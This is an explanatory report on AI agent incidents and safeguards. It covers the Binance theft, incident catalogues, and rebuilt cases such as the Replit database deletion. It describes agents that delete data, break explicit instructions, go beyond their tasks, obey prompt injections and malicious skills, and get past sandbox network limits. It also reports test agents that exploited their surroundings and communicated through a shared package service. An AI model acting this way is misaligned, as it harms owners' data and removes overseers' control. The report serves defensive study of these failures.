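On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. An AI tool that belonged to Binance played a part in one stage of the attack.

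*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's report of 3 November. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews for a fake company. The coding test he downloaded contained malware.

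On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises withdrawals. They emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

According to the timeline in Constantin's article, the AI tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others, and they reached the money with stolen credentials. Constantin goes further in the opening sentence, writing that they used the tool to take control of the wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, mentions a compromised engineer's laptop and access to a service container, but no AI tool.

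In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element of the hack. He says the other steps used familiar methods: a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to release software. "None of it required a model," he says. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious behaviour in video calls, but that sales interest is less of a concern here because Segal is playing down the attackers' use of AI.

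Neither Segal nor Constantin explains what the tool was for, what it could reach or how the attackers controlled it. The attackers may have given it instructions from the engineer's account, in which case it would have treated them as a legitimate user, or they may have exploited a flaw in it. An ordinary program for managing employees' computers might have worked just as well. So the theft shows that attackers can use a company's own AI tool, but not that these attackers needed it.

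In a homelab, someone who takes over the owner's laptop can usually reach the servers directly, because the owner logs in to them from there. In a company, separate accounts are meant to keep machines apart, but an internal tool that works across many employees' computers can connect them.

After the theft, Binance rebuilt the affected systems and revoked the engineers' credentials, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance promised to cover customers' losses, which few homelab owners or small companies could do.

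### When a home agent holds work credentials

The two settings overlap when an employee uses the same computer, account or agent for both. For example, if a developer runs OpenClaw at home and saves a work token on the same machine to fix something one evening, the agent can then access the company's code. The company's firewall and night staff won't detect a malicious skill running on the home machine, and the company's logs will show only a valid token.

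Parts of this chain have happened. In the Nx attack, intruders used a token stolen from one employee's computer to reach the company's AWS account. At Binance, a private job search gave the attackers a way into an employee's computer. In Glow's cases, agents doing company work published pictures through personal accounts. An agent on an employee's home server could plausibly give an intruder access to the employer, but that did not happen in any of these cases.

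Segal recommends running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine rather than on a work computer or one that holds personal projects. Many homelab owners already run virtual machines, which makes this easier for them. But if the new machine contains the old credentials, an agent inside it can reach the same systems as before.

Employees may also have a reason to hide what happened. Segal notes that someone who ran a fake employer's coding test has to admit to job hunting to report it. A developer whose home agent leaked a work token would similarly have to admit to keeping the token at home. Segal proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report such mistakes, because the stolen credentials keep working until somebody tells the company to revoke them.

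## Do attackers or the agents' own mistakes cause more harm?

Most publicly reported cases where an agent's action did real damage involved no attacker. That is the main result of ROGUE-AI, in which Wang and colleagues collected reported incidents and rebuilt many of them. A larger registry, however, is split nearly evenly between mistakes and attacks. Neither source can show which causes more total harm, because thefts are harder to notice than deletions and one theft can do more harm than many deletions.

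### Where the count of 62 comes from

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The agents found 253 and compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account. They corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two reports conflicted with their sources. According to one report's headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

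Of the 199 incidents kept, 72 did harm outside tests and demonstrations. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on finished products, and 76 of those were prompt injections. The other 38 came from AI companies' own evaluations (28) and threat reports about attack campaigns (10).

Published demonstrations are a poor guide to what has gone wrong so far. Researchers can publish a prompt injection as soon as they find one that works, but an agent that picks the wrong folder usually makes news only after it has deleted something.

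Data was the most common loss, in 32 of the 72 harmful incidents. The most common cause was the agent acting on the wrong target, followed by a serious step that no person had to confirm (21 incidents). In 10 incidents the agent went beyond its task, and in 7 it broke an explicit instruction.

Language models assigned these labels, so some may be wrong. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with every label for the attacker and the cause. Another model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without access to the first labels, and its labels for whether there was an attacker matched the first ones in 66 incidents. Even if the other six were all attacks that the first labels had missed, 56 of the 72 would have had no attacker. If instead all 10 campaigns from the threat reports were counted as doing real harm, 62 of 82 incidents would have had no attacker.

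The definition of an incident matters more, because the count covers only harmful actions that agents chose while working for legitimate owners. It excludes criminals who use an agent to break into a company, since the agent is doing what its malicious owner wants. It would also exclude an outsider who used the flaw in Azure's agent to eavesdrop, because the agent made no harmful decision. Among the incidents that are counted, mistakes clearly outnumber attacks.

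### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

A report can establish what an agent deleted but be wrong about why. Wang and colleagues test the stated reason by rebuilding the situation offline, together with a matched control. In the Replit case, the suspected cause is that development work and the live site shared a database.

The agent works in an isolated container on a small application with a production database of executives. The agent's standing instructions include a code freeze. The user reports that the application's search for executives is broken. The project's notes mention that testing and production share a database, and running the tests deletes and recreates the table of executives. If the agent runs the tests to check its repair, as a developer normally would, it wipes the live records.

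The control is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. After each session, a program checks whether the records are still in the production database, regardless of what the agent reports.

The five models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the explanation in the reports. The choice of model mattered too, since GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all 60 sessions of a longer test.

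Without the control, a model that often deletes data for unrelated reasons would seem to confirm any explanation. The researchers also checked most rebuilds before running the models. A scripted reckless agent had to cause the harm in the incident version but not be able to cause it in the control. A model from a different company than the builder's checked that an ordinary way of doing the task led to the danger. The builders were not allowed to add pressure or hints that weren't in the original report.

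### How often current models repeated the harm

The researchers made 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents and ran each model three times in every version. The share of sessions that ended in harm ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6-luna to 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the five models and omits two causes with only two rebuilds each.

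| Cause of the original incident | Rebuilds | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or altered component | 13 | 49% | 73% |
| Serious step without a confirmation or limit | 19 | 29% | 44% |
| Going beyond the task | 9 | 21% | 45% |
| Acting on the wrong target | 10 | 17% | 21% |
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 8 | 0% | 30% |
| Following an instruction in outside text | 43 | 0% | 28% |
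| Stating false facts | 4 | 0% | 20% |

Across all the kinds of attack that Wang and colleagues tested, rebuilds with an attacker caused more harm than rebuilds without one for three of the five models. The difference was 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and only 1 or 2 points for the other two. Wang and colleagues emphasise a narrower comparison, with prompt injection alone, in which rebuilds without an attacker caused more harm for all five models.

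Malicious components cause this reversal. When a user asks an agent to install a skill, the agent follows the skill's set-up steps, as a malicious author intends. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 sessions, although it rarely obeyed instructions planted in outside text. An attacker who can get a component installed therefore has a good chance of success, even against a model that resists prompt injection.

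The researchers wanted the rebuilds to cover every combination of setting and cause, so 60 of the 108 involved an attacker, compared with 10 of the 72 harmful incidents. The overall rates of 18% to 33% are therefore also not averages for real incidents.

### Why the agents took the harmful step

To find out why the agents went wrong, Wang and colleagues went back to the point just before the first harmful step in 208 harmful sessions. They had the same model choose the next step five times with nothing changed, then five times after each of several edits, such as removing the request that led to the harmful step or pointing out the danger. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a meaningless note of the same length did not.

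In 94 of the 118 sessions with at least one identified cause, the task had asked for the harmful step, the agent had never seen the danger, or both. Text from an attacker was a cause in 13 sessions, while innocent text from a third party misled the agent in 21.

In another 42 sessions, the agent had information about the danger but acted anyway, regardless of which edit the researchers made. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of these. A further 14 sessions involved mistakes that the model seldom repeated, and the remaining 34 had no clear explanation.

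An incident with Anthropic's agent Cowork shows that a harmful step can be part of the assigned task. Apple's iCloud can keep a file online and leave only an empty placeholder on the computer. While reorganising a user's documents, Cowork copied the placeholders to a new location and deleted the originals. Moving files normally includes removing the originals, so the deletion looked like the end of a successful job.

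An agent can still cause harm after seeing information about a danger if it doesn't understand the consequences. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, an earlier tool result had revealed the danger, for example by listing files with a size of zero. The agent didn't mention the danger before acting in any of the 164 sessions. Warnings that also explained the consequence reduced the harm.

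The choice of incident explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and the choice of model explained only 2%. An operator may therefore reduce harm more by separating two databases than by replacing the model, although the models differed widely on prompt injection.

Nearly all these sessions used one simple agent program that the researchers had written, so they could not show how much the program matters. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by combining four coding agent programs with five models. Across 10,000 harmless tasks, the agents did something outside their task in 19.51% of runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The agent program explained 56% of the variation between combinations, and the model explained 21%.

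In one of these tasks, the user only wanted to move an old database to a new structure. All four agents copied production passwords from a settings file into files they created. They could have referred to each password by name instead of copying it.

### What did not reproduce

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 rebuilds. The five current models repeated it in only 57 (53%), and older or weaker models repeated it in another 23. In 16 more, the harm recurred only after the researchers changed the rebuild, for instance by giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the original product. They never reproduced it in the remaining 12.

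If only an older model repeats an incident, newer models have probably stopped making that mistake, at least in the same form. If no model repeats it, as with the cloud versions of the Kiro outage and the DataTalks.Club deletion, the rebuild may lack whatever led the agent to the harmful step. Public reports of both incidents describe the final command but leave out much of the conversation and the tool results before it. The DataTalks.Club deletion, for example, came after an hour of decisions about duplicates and archives, which a short test can hardly recreate.

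The researchers also tested two finished products, Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (using GPT-5.6-sol), on ten rebuilds of destructive incidents with approval requests switched off. Each product did harm in 3 of 30 sessions, and all six harmful sessions involved the placeholder deletion. In the Replit rebuild, both products asked for permission because of the code freeze.

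The finished products' rate of 10% is lower than 18% to 33% mostly because of the choice of incidents, so it doesn't show that finished products are safer. On the same ten incidents in the researchers' own program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 4 of 30 sessions and GPT-5.6-sol in 3.

Newer models may also do better. On 63 of the rebuilds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. It also no longer deleted the originals of the placeholders. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 other rebuilds.

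### A registry with a nearly even split

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports from 2022 to early September 2026. It records separately how each incident became public and whether anyone suffered real harm. Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

| How the incident became public | Records | With real harm |
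|---|---|---|
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Flaw disclosed so that its maker could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

People mostly report a mistake because it has already done damage, while researchers disclose a flaw to prevent damage. The first and third rows therefore don't establish that mistakes are far more dangerous than attacks. They do show that a count of known flaws can't be used in place of a count of losses. In one of the two disclosures with real harm, somebody had used a leaked release token to publish an unauthorised version of a package.

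The first two rows are the better comparison, and there attacks slightly outnumber failures, 92 to 87. Of the 87 harmful failures, 43 involved physical autonomous machines without a generative model, which have little to do with agents that run servers. If we count only generative systems in which the agent itself acted, the detailed figures from Kumar and colleagues show 44 harmful attacks and 34 harmful failures.

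This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' count of 62 harmful incidents without an attacker and 10 with one. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Kumar and colleagues include misuse as a category, whereas Wang and colleagues exclude cases where an agent obeyed a malicious owner and count attack campaigns from threat reports separately. The two teams also searched different sources over different periods. Finding out how much each difference contributes would require matching the records one by one.

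The security company Cyera published a third count, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). Halamish and Tokarev started from 7,246 records and verified 344 cases up to May 2026. In 188 of them, an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker. The count is hard to use because its three categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither the 344 nor the 188.

### How serious the mistakes are

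The study by Al Hasan and Biswas covers only failures during ordinary use, so it can't show whether attacks or mistakes do more harm. The researchers and their annotators confirmed 547 failures from 16,586 public bug reports and rated the severity of 326 of those failures (60%) as high or critical. "High" means that recovery took extensive manual work, and "critical" means immediate and irreversible harm.

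The failures caused data loss in 170 cases, a security breach in 101 and financial loss in 48, and a single failure could count in more than one category. Secrets can leak without anyone stealing them. In one breach, a developer asked an agent to find out why a web service was rejecting requests. The agent searched the computer for credentials, took some from a settings file and used them in a request, which exposed them in an outside company's logs.

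The most common failure was breaking a limit the user had set (221 cases), ahead of destroying data or code (134). More than 65% of the failures happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up systems. This may be because these tasks require permission to change things, or because developers give agents these tasks more often.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 reports of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Among the 207 reports in the first two groups, 44% involved unwanted writing, such as replacing real content with invented data. Another 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaks of secrets. In 42% of the 207, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on.

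Of the losses where recovery could be judged from the reports, 40% were partly or completely permanent. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the command line reads that character as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder.

Prompt injection was a factor in 21 of the 290 reports, while a wrong action by the model was a factor in 130. Wang and colleagues also found few prompt injections, but both teams relied on public reports and may have missed the same attacks.

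### Why none of these counts gives a rate

To calculate how often agents do harm, researchers would also need to know how often agents run without doing any, and none of these studies includes that number. Suppose two agents each appear in 50 incident reports, but people have run the first in one million sessions and the second in 100 million. The first is 100 times as likely to cause a reported incident in a given session, yet the two look equally dangerous in a catalogue.

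This is also why readers can't use the catalogues to rank companies. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, Anthropic's products appear in 53, OpenAI's in 50 and Microsoft's in 11. The researchers suspect that the counts reflect how many users each company has and how open it is. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents from the companies' own evaluations.

The same problem affects comparisons between years. For 2025, the same collection has 13 incidents without an attacker and 50 with one. For 2026, up to the end of October, it has 77 without an attacker and 59 with one. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also used them more and may have become more willing to report accidents. Halamish and Tokarev found a sharp rise starting in December 2025 and linked it to companies adopting coding agents.

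The number of records also depends heavily on who publishes. Of the 336 records that Kumar and colleagues collected on generative agents that took actions, 75 came from a single research website. When they removed the ten largest sources, the share of incidents with real harm rose from 24% to 40%. They also count each attack campaign as one record, however many victims it had, so the Nx attack, which exposed secrets of more than 1,700 users, would count as much as one developer's lost database.

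Laboratory tests have a known number of sessions, but their percentages apply only to those tests. Qu and colleagues used software that steered their runs towards the scenarios most likely to make each agent overstep, so their 19.51% is probably higher than a random sample of the same scenarios would give. Some of the oversteps were only extra files. The rates from Wang and colleagues apply only once an agent encounters a danger.

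METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades severity by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, rather than by the harm done, so an incident with no loss can rank above one in which a company lost its data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by August and wants AI companies to track them systematically. The companies are better placed than outside researchers to calculate an incident rate, because they can also count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

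### Could attackers still be the greater danger?

Accidents are easier to notice than thefts. A developer will see an empty database within minutes but may not notice a stolen password, because it still works. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately, and about 8% never did. The unnoticed cases typically involved silent credential theft reported by security researchers, so a catalogue that depends on victims' reports will miss many such thefts.

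Halamish and Tokarev also argue that leaks and faulty access controls often go unreported, because companies fix them quietly or never discover them. But that also applies to accidental leaks, such as the 13,000 screenshots that Glow found, which had escaped the usual checks. Better reporting would therefore reveal more attacks and more accidents.

Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 involved no attacker and 10 did. Attacks and mistakes would be equally common if mistakes were 6.2 times as likely as attacks to become public. Nobody has measured that ratio. It could plausibly be that high for attacks that steal credentials, but probably not for attacks that delete data, because victims notice those as quickly as accidental deletions.

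Attackers also adapt when a defence stops them, whereas accidental hazards such as a badly named database don't. The low rates for prompt injection come largely from attacks that were already public, and researchers who kept adjusting their attacks got past all 12 of the published defences they tested. Attackers can also act quickly on published research. Somebody exploited the flaw in Cline's bug-sorting agent eight days after a researcher described it. The small number of harmful prompt injections up to October 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the years ahead.

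Cost is the strongest argument that attackers cause more harm. Halamish and Tokarev list three cases in which agents stuck in a loop ran up bills of $47,000. The $6.3 billion stolen from Binance is about 134,000 times as large as one such bill. This comparison overstates the agents' role, because the thieves may not have needed Binance's AI tool. Accidents can also be very large, as Amazon's 15-hour outage in October 2025 showed, although ordinary automation caused that one.

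Whether accidents or attacks matter more to an operator depends on what the agent can reach. Suppose the yearly chance is 6% for a serious accident and 1% for a successful attack, roughly the ratio in the count by Wang and colleagues. A homelab owner who would lose $3,000 worth of work either way has an expected yearly loss of $180 from accidents and $30 from attacks. A shop might lose $20,000 if an agent deleted its orders, but $500,000 if a thief took its customers' data. Its expected yearly loss is $1,200 from accidents and $5,000 from attacks, even though accidents are more likely.

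## Which safeguards work, and how well have they been tested?

In most of the incidents described so far, the safeguards that helped, or would have helped, don't depend on the model being right. For example, a credential that can't delete a database protects the database whether the agent is deceived or confused. But researchers have rarely tested such safeguards one at a time, and the best results come from a few dozen sessions per model.

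### Limiting what the agent can reach

A narrow credential permits only the operations that a task needs, and a short-lived one stops working when the task is over. Suppose an agent has to restart a web server. The company's login system issues a token that can only be used to restart that server and expires after ten minutes. The request fails if the agent picks the wrong server, and a thief who finds the token in a log the next day can't use it. The agent at PocketOS could delete the production volume because the token it found in an unrelated file was neither narrow nor short-lived.

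Somebody has to work out in advance which permissions each task needs, and granting too few blocks useful work. In Takayama's test, AWS's agent found a missing firewall rule but couldn't restore it, because AWS had not included that action in the agent's list of allowed actions. A narrow credential also can't prevent misuse of the permissions it grants. For example, an agent allowed to delete old orders can delete the wrong ones.

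Companies can also keep production in a separate cloud account that the agent can't log in to. This guards against acting on the wrong target, the most common cause of real harm in ROGUE-AI, because a command sent to production by mistake fails. In a reconstruction of the Replit deletion, a separate test database prevented the loss in every session. But the company has to pay for a second set of systems and keep it matched to production, and the agent can't investigate faults in live records. The separation fails if someone leaves a production key in a file that the agent can read.

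A sandbox is a virtual machine or container that holds only what one task requires and can contact only certain addresses. It protects the owner's other files and stored passwords even if the agent installs a malicious package, but it doesn't protect the files inside it.

Isolation often gets in the way of legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes poorly suited to the task contributed to 41 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. Some blocked test suites or access to graphics processors. The agent program then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push people to switch the sandbox off. Of the six coding agents they compared, only Codex and Cursor isolated shell commands by default, and both could fall back to running them without isolation.

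A sandbox may also have gaps. OpenAI's test agents communicated through a package service that their sandboxes shared. Wang and colleagues cite another test, in which Perplexity told agents built on twelve models to attack its sandbox, and several agents got past the sandbox's network restrictions.

### Checking an action before it runs

A dry run, such as Terraform's plan, calculates what a command would change without changing anything. It can reveal a wrong target if a person or program checks the result. A company could have its release system reject any plan that deletes a database. Dry runs require little except time, but many programs don't offer one, and the live system may change between the preview and the real run.

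Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that gives a similar preview for any program that changes files. The agent can work with its changes as if they were final, but YoloFS doesn't apply them to the original files until the user accepts them. The agent can also see what each command did and go back to an earlier state.

In tests of YoloFS, agents were given 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. They noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and needed the user less often. These are small tests by the system's own developers. YoloFS also can't hold back requests already sent to a cloud provider or to a database on another computer.

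Asking a person to confirm an action can prevent any harm that the person recognises, whether or not an attacker is involved. However, it adds waiting time, and frequent requests make people less attentive. The request may also leave out the information a person needs to recognise the harm. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent runs an ordinary command to build a program, and a malicious package in the project uses the build to read the user's login key. The request for approval would look the same without the malicious package, so even an attentive user would probably approve it.

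### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its source, and the label stays with the data when the agent copies or combines it. Before a tool call runs, a program checks the labels against a set of rules. Suppose a stranger files a support ticket that instructs an agent to look up the customer table and post some of it in the ticket. If the agent tries to do this, the program blocks the post without having to recognise the instruction as an attack, because the rules forbid sending customer records anywhere an outsider can read them.

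This mainly prevents leaks and stops outside text from controlling where data goes or what the agent does with it. It helps little when an agent misunderstands its user and deletes the wrong folder, because no suspicious data is involved. Developers have to label every source and write the rules. Rules that are too strict block legitimate work, such as combining customers' messages with their records to answer them.

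### Undoing the damage

With soft delete, the system hides a deleted item but keeps it for a set period, such as the 48 hours that Railway now allows for volumes. The owner pays for the extra storage and has to notice the loss before that period ends. Soft delete may not cover changes within an item, such as overwritten rows. It also fails if the agent's credential lets it permanently erase deleted items.

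A backup that the agent can't reach protects against all of these, up to the time of the last copy. A separate backup computer can fetch the data, for example, so that the main server holds no login for the backup storage. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., the owner loses 21 hours of work. More frequent copies reduce that loss but cost more. The owner also has to practise restoring, because a backup may be incomplete. Grigorev's nightly job now does this.

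Recovery was often hard in the cases Zhong and colleagues studied. Where the reports gave enough information, 31% of the losses were easy to reverse, for example from a project's version history, and 29% took substantial effort. The rest were partly or completely permanent.

### How the safeguards did in ROGUE-AI

ROGUE-AI is the broadest controlled comparison of safeguards for agents. Wang and colleagues took safeguards from the incident reports or the vendors' later fixes and added them to 62 of the 108 incidents they had rebuilt. For 25 of these, they also wrote variants of the incident meant to get around the safeguard. The table shows how many sessions ended in harm.

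| Safeguard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on outside text | 2 of 39 | 10 of 39 | 11 of 39 | 0 of 39 | 3 of 42 |
| Checks on individual tools | 7 of 144 | 5 of 144 | 5 of 144 | 3 of 144 | 6 of 154 |
| The same checks, varied versions | 22 of 69 | 30 of 69 | 22 of 69 | 7 of 69 | 17 of 76 |
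| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 |
| Data-flow tracking, varied versions | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 14 |

Without any safeguard, the models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions across all the rebuilds. Each safeguard was tested on a different set of incidents, so the rows don't give an exact ranking. Confirmation wasn't tested on varied versions of its incidents, so its clean record comes from an easier test than the one used for data-flow tracking.

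The checks on individual tools kept harm to 2–5% of sessions, but the rate was 10–43% in the varied versions. This group of checks combines lists of allowed or forbidden actions, spending limits and narrow credentials, so the results don't show how well a narrow credential works alone. A narrow credential should be harder to get around than a list of forbidden commands. A database role, for example, blocks an operation however the agent words the request, whereas in 52 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a filter checked a command's wording and missed its effect.

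Checking a tool's description for changes can be very effective. In one rebuild, the description changed after the user had approved the tool. When the program identified the approved tool only by name, 15 of 16 sessions ended in harm. When it compared a digital fingerprint of the description at every call, none of 16 did. With this check, the user would also have to approve each honest update.

Safeguards can also stop an agent from finishing its work. GPT-5.6-luna completed the user's task in 94 of 234 sessions without a safeguard (40%) but in only 7 of 27 with confirmation (26%). Wang and colleagues think it was left waiting for an answer, or the simulated user refused a necessary step. With data-flow tracking, it completed 18 of 27 (67%). The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a safeguard. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of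 27 with confirmation (78%) and 154 of 234 without a safeguard (66%). Since the sessions with confirmation covered a different mix of tasks, the true effect on completion could be better or worse for any of the models.

### Warnings that name the danger

Wang and colleagues also tested ways to help models recognise danger. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 rebuilds in which it had nearly always done harm, then changed one thing at a time. The most successful change was adding a note after each tool result that stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the production database.

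| What the researchers changed | Share of sessions with harm, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% to 98% |
| Added a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
| Provided a safe way to do the task without mentioning it | 67% to 100% |
| Repeated the relevant rule in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Added a note that stated the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
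| Named the safe way in the task | 17% to 60% |
| Added a note that stated the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

The 2.5% is 1 of 40 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other models improved less. Repeating a rule helped little, perhaps because the models didn't identify their next step as one the rule covered. Naming the safe method worked much better, and an operator can do that in one line of the task description.

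A warning can only cover a danger that somebody already knows about, and an operator who knows that the tests delete the production database should give the tests a different database. Warnings are more useful from toolmakers, who know which operations are destructive but can't change how each customer has set up a system. Even then, operators should still remove the model's permission to delete, because one model did harm in 62% of sessions despite a warning.

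### How much "0 of 27" proves

No model did harm in its 27 sessions with confirmation, but this result is compatible with a true rate of harm as high as about 12%. That figure is the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval. For zero harmful sessions out of *n*, the upper end is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96 and z² is about 3.84. With 27 sessions, this gives 3.84 / 30.84, or about 12%.

If an agent does harm in 5% of sessions that contain a danger, it still has about a 25% chance (0.95^27) of getting through 27 of them without harm. A company that saw this clean result and then ran the agent through 1,000 such sessions should expect harm in about 50. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the researchers would need about 380 sessions in a row without harm.

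The calculation also treats the sessions as independent, which they weren't. Each model ran three times in each situation, so the 27 sessions probably cover only nine different situations. Confirmation might fail to catch a danger in an untested situation.

The person doing the confirming matters even more. The simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and it judged the last request as carefully as the first. In Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue, tired testers let through about 95% of planted dangerous commands. The two experiments used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but 0 of 27 is clearly a best case for confirmation.

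A real person can also be wrong about the task. Grigorev agreed to the command that deleted his course platform because he thought it would remove only duplicates. Operators can make real confirmation more like simulated confirmation by asking rarely and showing the effect of an action instead of the command. A request such as "this will delete the live orders table, which has 48,000 rows" is harder to approve by habit.

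### One home server and one company database

Suppose one agent checks and updates a home server that holds a family's photos. Another answers employees' questions about a company's database of orders and customers, and prepares changes to its structure. The safeguards might look like this:

| Safeguard | Home server | Company database |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | A read-only token for nightly checks, and a one-hour token for each update | Read access to the columns that the employee who is asking may see |
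| Separate production account | A second virtual machine for trying out updates | A test database with invented customers, in its own cloud account |
| Isolated machine | A virtual machine for the agent, without the owner's login keys | A container that can contact only the test database and a read-only replica |
| Dry run | A list of the programs that an update would replace | A trial of the change on a temporary copy |
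| Confirmation | The owner approves updates in the morning | A second developer approves the change, and the release system applies it |
| Data-flow tracking | Probably too much work, so the owner keeps the agent away from email instead | A rule that customer records can't go to outside addresses |
| Soft delete | A snapshot before each update, kept for two weeks | Deleted tables stay recoverable for seven days |
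| Backups out of reach | A second computer fetches copies every night | Copies in another account that only two administrators can open |

At home, the agent could still copy a password from a log into one of its reports. The owner has no colleague to question a bad update. A family that loses its photos at 11 p.m. can recover only those in the previous night's copy. The owner could also lose both computers to theft or fire, so one copy should be kept outside the home.

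In the company, the agent can't change live data, so the main remaining risk is that it includes more customer details in an answer than the employee needs. If both developers overlook a mistake that rounds some prices wrongly, the error may go unnoticed for weeks, and by then the recent backups will contain the wrong prices too. Anyone who takes over the release system can also change the database without using the agent.

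Backups do little to reduce losses from data theft. In the earlier online shop example, the expected yearly loss was $1,200 from accidents and $5,000 from attacks. If a backup cuts the cost of a deletion from $20,000 to $2,000, the expected loss from accidents falls to $120, but the loss from attacks stays at $5,000 because it comes from stolen customer data. To reduce that loss, the shop has to limit what the agent can read or where it can send data.

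### What governments advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. The Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), repeats this limit. Six agencies from five countries published the guidance jointly: CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity; the US National Security Agency (NSA); the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC); and agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

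Taken literally, the limit would rule out much of the work that AWS and Microsoft sell their agents for, such as repairing production systems. But the guidance also says that a person should approve actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, so the agencies apparently expect some organisations to exceed the limit.

Most of these safeguards appear in the joint guidance. It recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, separate zones for high-risk agents, and a default of stopping to ask a person when the agent is uncertain. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance calls for reversibility but gives no specific advice on backups. This gap matters because the outcome of many of the incidents depended on backups.

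It also recommends written "do-not-do" rules, which the ROGUE-AI results suggest are weak unless something else enforces them. The agencies give invented scenarios instead of test results, and acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably.

In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) joined NSA and CISA in publishing a second document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but says they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Like the May guidance, it starts from least privilege. It adds single-use machines, network access restricted to a list of addresses where possible, and a way to stop agents quickly. It also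 tells developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, as OpenAI's test agents did in July.

The October document focuses on actions that nobody told the agent to take, and its definition of a control incident excludes harm caused mainly by prompt injection. The May guidance covers both such actions and prompt injection, so it better suits a company with an ordinary database agent.

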